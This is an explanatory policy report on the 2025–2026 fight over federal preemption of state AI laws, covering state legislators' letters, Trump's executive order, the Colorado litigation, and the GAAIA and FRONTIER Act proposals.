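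Republicans were also divided. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had spoken out against the plan before the legislators sent their letter. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida also opposed it, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025). Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in". He also said the White House was working on a compromise that might leave some areas of AI regulation to the states. If so, Republicans were still negotiating among themselves over what to preempt when the defense bill was almost finished.

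It is uncertain whether the armed services committees refused the provision or Scalise withdrew it before they had to decide, since neither committee immediately responded when Bloomberg asked for comment. Both had produced versions of the bill without the provision, and they had good reason to keep it out, because it had nothing to do with defense and could have lost votes for the bill.

The legislators' letter probably mattered less than any of this. It came after the main Republican critics had stated their opposition and after Markey and Warren had written to their colleagues. ARI gave state legislators some of the credit. In the statement that Belanger quotes, it listed them first in a coalition that also included parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. ARI had announced the letter, so it had an interest in crediting them. Broadband Breakfast's report on the provision's failure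 lists Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors as the fierce opponents and does not mention state legislatures.

The June letter may have had more influence in November than the new one did. Markey and Warren cited the "state lawmakers" who had joined governors and attorneys general against the moratorium earlier in the year. Jonathan Walter, a policy adviser at the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, told Quinlan he doubted the second attempt would succeed, and he also mentioned the outcry from state legislators. Members of Congress and advocates already knew that legislators of both parties opposed a ban. The November letter confirmed that the opposition had lasted, though fewer Republicans signed it.

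### The December executive order

Nine days after Scalise's announcement, Trump signed the executive order that Republicans in Congress had asked him to delay. It does not override any state law. A president cannot preempt state law by decree, and Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains that the order instead sets federal agencies to work on lawsuits, guidance and funding conditions. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its main instructions were:

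- The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish, within 90 days, an evaluation identifying "onerous" state laws. It also had to make the states with those laws ineligible for certain leftover BEAD money, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies were to consider whether they could limit discretionary grants to states that either had no conflicting AI law or signed an agreement not to enforce it while they received the money.
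- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs".
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules.
- Two White House advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress.

The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centers and the state's own use of AI from only the last of these instructions. Its text does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, but the White House said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

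The funding conditions revived the approach Cruz had tried in June. States expected to have about $21 billion of BEAD money left after paying for their broadband projects, far more than the $500 million in the final versions of the Senate moratorium. Trump ordered the Commerce Secretary to use BEAD in the way Cantwell had warned of, without a new statute.

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force required by the order on January 9, 2026, but the Commerce Department and the FTC missed their March 11 deadline. Commerce had still not published its list of onerous laws in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. This also delayed the Federal Communications Commission, whose 90 days began only when the list came out.

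Guidance on the leftover broadband money was late too. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs BEAD, said in March that it needed more time to review comments (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In early September it said that further guidance was not coming soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). At the end of that month, states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of their BEAD money (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

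On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump had criticized by name in the order. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on April 24, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* described this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department's press release did not mention the task force, so the link to the order is likely but not certain.

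No court ruled on the law before Colorado replaced it. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a new version that centers on notifying consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that opposes preemption, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have pushed legislators toward a weaker law, but efforts to amend the original and postpone its effective date were already under way when xAI sued. Still, the weaker law is the closest thing the order has to a success.

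In July, nearly four months after its deadline, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Under the commission's theory, a law like Colorado's is implicitly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on November 29, treated it as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

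State legislatures meanwhile passed more AI laws than before. According to NCSL figures cited in Niparko's *AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), states introduced 1,539 bills and enacted 280 in 2026, compared with more than 1,000 and about 100 in 2025. Republicans introduced some of the new bills. In Illinois, a bill requiring independent audits of advanced AI developers passed with almost no opposition from either party. Its sponsor, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, telling the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent" (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, ABC News, 2026).

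The totals don't rule out that the order discouraged particular bills or led sponsors to weaken them. The Associated Press found legislators turning from broad laws on AI bias to narrower ones, but it attributed the change to the failure of earlier bills, which governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed because they considered the bills too hard on the industry.

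## The letters' arguments and the replies to them

The June and November letters made the same arguments. Both said that states are good places to test policy, that Congress acts slowly, and that a broad ban would override many unrelated laws. Supporters of preemption answered mainly that following many sets of rules is costly. In 2026 the dispute shifted because members of Congress began to offer federal safety rules in exchange for preemption.

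### States as laboratories

Both letters called the states "laboratories of democracy". The June signers warned against freezing policy "at a time when experimentation is vital", according to Common Dreams. The November signers added that states are "directly accountable to their residents", according to MLex. The image comes from a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that a single state could try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country".

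Supporters of preemption doubt that an AI experiment can stay inside one state. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so a change in training that satisfies California also affects customers in Texas, who cannot vote out California's legislators. More than 40 organizations made this argument to Congress in Americans for Prosperity's letter *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). They warned that a few states could set "de facto national standards", which they said undermines democratic accountability.

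California's SB 53, a 2025 safety law for developers of the most advanced models, gives both sides some support. New York and Illinois adopted very similar transparency rules. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, one of the two LawAI lawyers who had analyzed the Blackburn-Cruz deal, found that the draft Great American AI Act (GAAIA) of June 2026 took some provisions almost word for word from the California law. A federal bill built on a state statute is what the laboratory argument predicts. But SB 53 had been in force for only about five months by then, so the drafters had little evidence of how well it worked. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, had complied by publishing a short, general safety document.

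### Speed and the record of Congress

The June signers wrote that state and local governments are "more nimble in their response than Congress and federal agencies", StateScoop reported. The number of new state laws supports their claim that states act faster. But Colorado passed its algorithmic discrimination law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect, so states do not always keep the laws they pass quickly.

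States also have less capacity to carry out technical rules. Illinois requires independent audits of large AI developers, but the developers pay the auditors, and the law does not explicitly authorize an agency to write detailed standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. A federal agency with the power to license auditors could prevent that, if it chose to.

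The legislators argued in their letters that Congress had failed to act on earlier technologies. The June signers cited "the long absence of federal action to address privacy and social media harms", according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, and said that a ban lasting until Congress acted would also undermine enforcement in those two areas. Representative Obernolte saw Congress's slowness as a reason for the moratorium, which he described as a stopgap. He told a House hearing that Congress had limited time to solve the problem "before the states get too far ahead". The Americans for Prosperity coalition also wanted a pause so that Congress could write a lasting framework.

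It is uncertain whether Congress would use such a pause, and its record on privacy is discouraging. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said in 2019 that a comprehensive federal privacy law would be the "first best solution". Congress had still not passed one when he quoted that remark in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, which opposed a blanket moratorium.

A pause could also weaken the pressure for a federal law, since companies that face no state rules have less reason to accept federal ones. Obernolte's record fits this. He supported the 2025 moratorium, which offered almost nothing in return. After it failed, he spent months looking for a Democratic partner and accepted binding safety rules to get one. State laws had given Democrats something to trade. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who joined him, instead attributed her decision to the hacking abilities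 of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026.

### The breadth of the ban

The signers listed laws they expected a ban to halt. MacKenzie summarized the June list as ranging from consumer transparency to protections for artists, and the November signers mentioned government procurement and patient protections. The signers were right that a ban would halt consumer transparency rules such as Utah's, but Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists, might have survived.

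Procurement was a good example of overreach in the House text, which exempted state purchasing rules that made it easier to adopt AI but not rules requiring agencies to test software for bias before buying it. Compliance costs are a weak reason to override such a rule, because a company that dislikes a state's conditions can decline the contract. Even Trump's executive order exempted such rules from its planned preemption law.

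The coalition's general answer was that existing laws would continue to apply during a pause. That answer holds for an ordinary fraud statute but is less convincing for the mixed statutes the June signers had in mind, such as privacy laws with special rules for automated decisions.

### The cost of fifty sets of rules

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. Senator Rounds also worried about a "hodgepodge". The Americans for Prosperity coalition argued that companies pass compliance costs on to consumers, and that large firms can absorb costs that would keep startups out of the market.

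California's law on training data requires developers of any size, including startups, to publish summaries of the data they used, so a small open-source project has the same duty as Google. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gave this as a reason to preempt the law.

Some supporters of preemption weakened their case by exaggerating the number of state AI laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who also signed the coalition's letter, spoke of a "patchwork of over 1,000 AI-related laws", as quoted in Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The article's subheading put the number in force at nearly 100, with almost 1,000 more to come. Thierer's figure is close to the number of bills states introduced in 2025, and they enacted only about a tenth as many.

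The argument about cost needs only two incompatible laws, though, not a thousand. The main state laws on advanced models differ but do not contradict each other. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A company that reports within 72 hours therefore meets all three deadlines. It still has to track three statutes, and the burden is growing because the number of new state AI laws nearly tripled in 2026. The coalition did not estimate the size of this burden in its letter.

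The evidence about international competition is thin on both sides. Cruz said the moratorium would stop states from "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation", and the coalition said that fragmented rules put the United States at a disadvantage against global competitors. Neither gave an example of an American company losing ground to a Chinese rival because of a state law. California Attorney General (2025) replied that the state was home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. Most of them were there before its AI safety law, so the figure is better evidence of how they coped with California's older privacy rules than of the safety law's effects.

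Few state officials publicly argued for preemption. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, came close in 2024. In his statement on signing the algorithmic discrimination law, he warned that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation and asked for a cohesive federal approach. The coalition included several state-policy think tanks, such as the Goldwater Institute in Arizona and the Mackinac Center in Michigan, but no state officeholders signed its letter. More commonly, officials such as Weiser and the California legislators wanted Congress to set national rules but opposed a ban without them.

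### What the Constitution allows

Some legislators, including Guffey, also questioned whether Congress had the power to impose the moratorium. Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester cited the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government.

The claim that states have a general right to keep their own protections is weak. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, which plainly covers software that companies sell across the country, and a valid federal law can override state protections, even on health and safety.

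The Tenth Amendment does limit how Congress can act. Congress may not force state officials to run a federal program, and under *Murphy v. NCAA*, the gambling case that the California legislators cited, it may not give orders to state legislatures. The wording of the House moratorium looked like such an order.

However, the Court warned in *Murphy* against relying too much on a provision's wording. Its example was the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which forbids states to enforce laws on airline prices, routes and services. The justices read that ban as giving airlines a federal right to operate free of such laws. Defenders of the moratorium could have argued that it gave AI companies a similar right. They could also have pointed to the Internet Tax Freedom Act, under which Congress has barred states from taxing internet access since 1998 without creating a federal tax in its place. The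 Californians' argument was plausible, but these precedents made it uncertain.

The Senate's version made the moratorium a condition of federal money, which raised the separate question of whether that condition was constitutional. Congress may attach conditions to grants if they are clear and related to the program, and if states have a real choice to refuse. In 2012 the Supreme Court found that Congress had gone too far when it threatened to take away all of a state's Medicaid money, which was over 10 percent of a typical state's budget. The final Senate versions put only $500 million at risk across all the states, so a court would probably have found that states had a real choice. A threat to the whole $42 billion broadband program would have been easier to challenge.

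None of this settles whether preemption is wise. A court could have upheld the moratorium and left every policy objection in the letters standing.

### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

Both letters left room for federal AI law. The June signers said they "stand ready to work with federal lawmakers", and the November signers offered to collaborate on national policy. ARI's president, Brad Carson, had also been open to targeted preemption as part of a federal framework. Neither letter specified what an adequate framework would contain.

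The White House's own proposal, made on March 20, 2026, asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set a minimally burdensome national standard, while preserving some state authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Less than three weeks earlier, 51 state legislators had asked Trump in a letter to let the states lead, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *50 GOP Lawmakers Urge Trump to Allow States to Lead on AI*.

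Blackburn proposed a narrower preemption. Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption* explains that her bill would set a federal minimum and override only state laws that conflict with it. States could still adopt stronger protections.

The most detailed offer was GAAIA, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4 with two more members from each party. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI after its release and enforce general laws on matters such as civil rights, copyright and consumer privacy.

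In return, the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks and hire federally licensed auditors. Smaller developers of advanced models would also have to report serious safety incidents. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could help enforce the rules.

Carson nevertheless called preempting state laws a "generational mistake" and said the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". He had taken a softer position in June 2025. The draft covered every state law aimed at AI development, so Carson could reasonably say that it was broader than the targeted preemption he had been willing to discuss. But ARI had begun running advertisements in Massachusetts against preemption days before the draft came out, which suggests that it wanted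 to defeat the preemption provision more than to bargain over it.

### The June 2026 letter

ARI published a third letter from state legislators on June 16, 2026, this time against GAAIA. It had 203 signers from 42 states, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, 2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the letter with Louis Blessing, a Republican state senator from Ohio. Fifty-one of the signers, including Guffey and Larson, had also signed in June 2025.

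The parties were almost even again, with 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The Republican share had risen from 37 percent in November to 48 percent. Bullock thought neither lead sponsor had party leaders' backing, so Republicans who signed may have risked less than they did in November, when they opposed Trump's public request.

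Support was uneven across the country. Vermont supplied 28 signers, while California, whose laws the draft would directly override, supplied one.

The signers objected mainly that GAAIA would override state laws on AI development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). This would have been fair to say of the House moratorium, but it is wrong about the GAAIA draft's catastrophic-risk provisions, which would replace the California, New York and Illinois laws with similar federal rules. Bullock thought these rules would be stronger than the state versions because the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for companies' safety documents and license their auditors. The letter does not mention any of these rules.

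The objection is stronger for other laws on AI development. California requires large AI companies to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video, and GAAIA would replace part of that law with voluntary standards. Bullock concluded that the draft would almost certainly preempt Texas's ban on developing AI systems with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. General criminal laws on such material would remain, but the draft has no equivalent rule for developers.

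The signers also feared that companies would use the provision in court against laws its drafters meant to spare. They described it as covering laws "related to" AI development, which is broader than the draft's phrase, "specifically regulating". Courts may still read the draft's phrase broadly. In a 2012 case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law already did. By the same reasoning, a company could challenge an Idaho child safety law for chatbots if the only realistic way to comply was to retrain the model.

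Bullock called GAAIA the best federal framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written. Bullock's main objection was that it would also block state laws that legislatures might pass over the next three years. Bullock proposed overriding only the state laws that the federal rules replaced, while the letter asked Congress to reject GAAIA's preemption altogether.

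### Preemption bills at the end of 2026

The sponsors moved partway toward that remedy on July 23, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill drawn from GAAIA. Representative Jay Obernolte's office presented it as a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, welcomed its "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

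Carson also saw improvements, but in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* he objected that state laws would lose force immediately, while the private auditing market meant to oversee companies would take years to set up. He also feared that courts might apply the preemption clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. The FRONTIER Act also dropped GAAIA's three-year limit.

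| | House moratorium, 2025 | GAAIA draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of preemption | 10 years | 3 years | No end date |
| State laws it targets | Most laws regulating AI | Laws specifically regulating AI development | Laws on catastrophic risk from advanced models |
| New federal duties for AI developers | None | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Safety plans, incident reports, audits |

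In the Senate, Thune, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters, that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published a text, so it was unclear how far that provision would reach. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance of passing AI legislation before the midterm elections.

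By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a general preemption of state AI laws. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November. Axios had predicted in June that if they took the House, their own AI framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal as the main bill. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thought a federal standard could follow.
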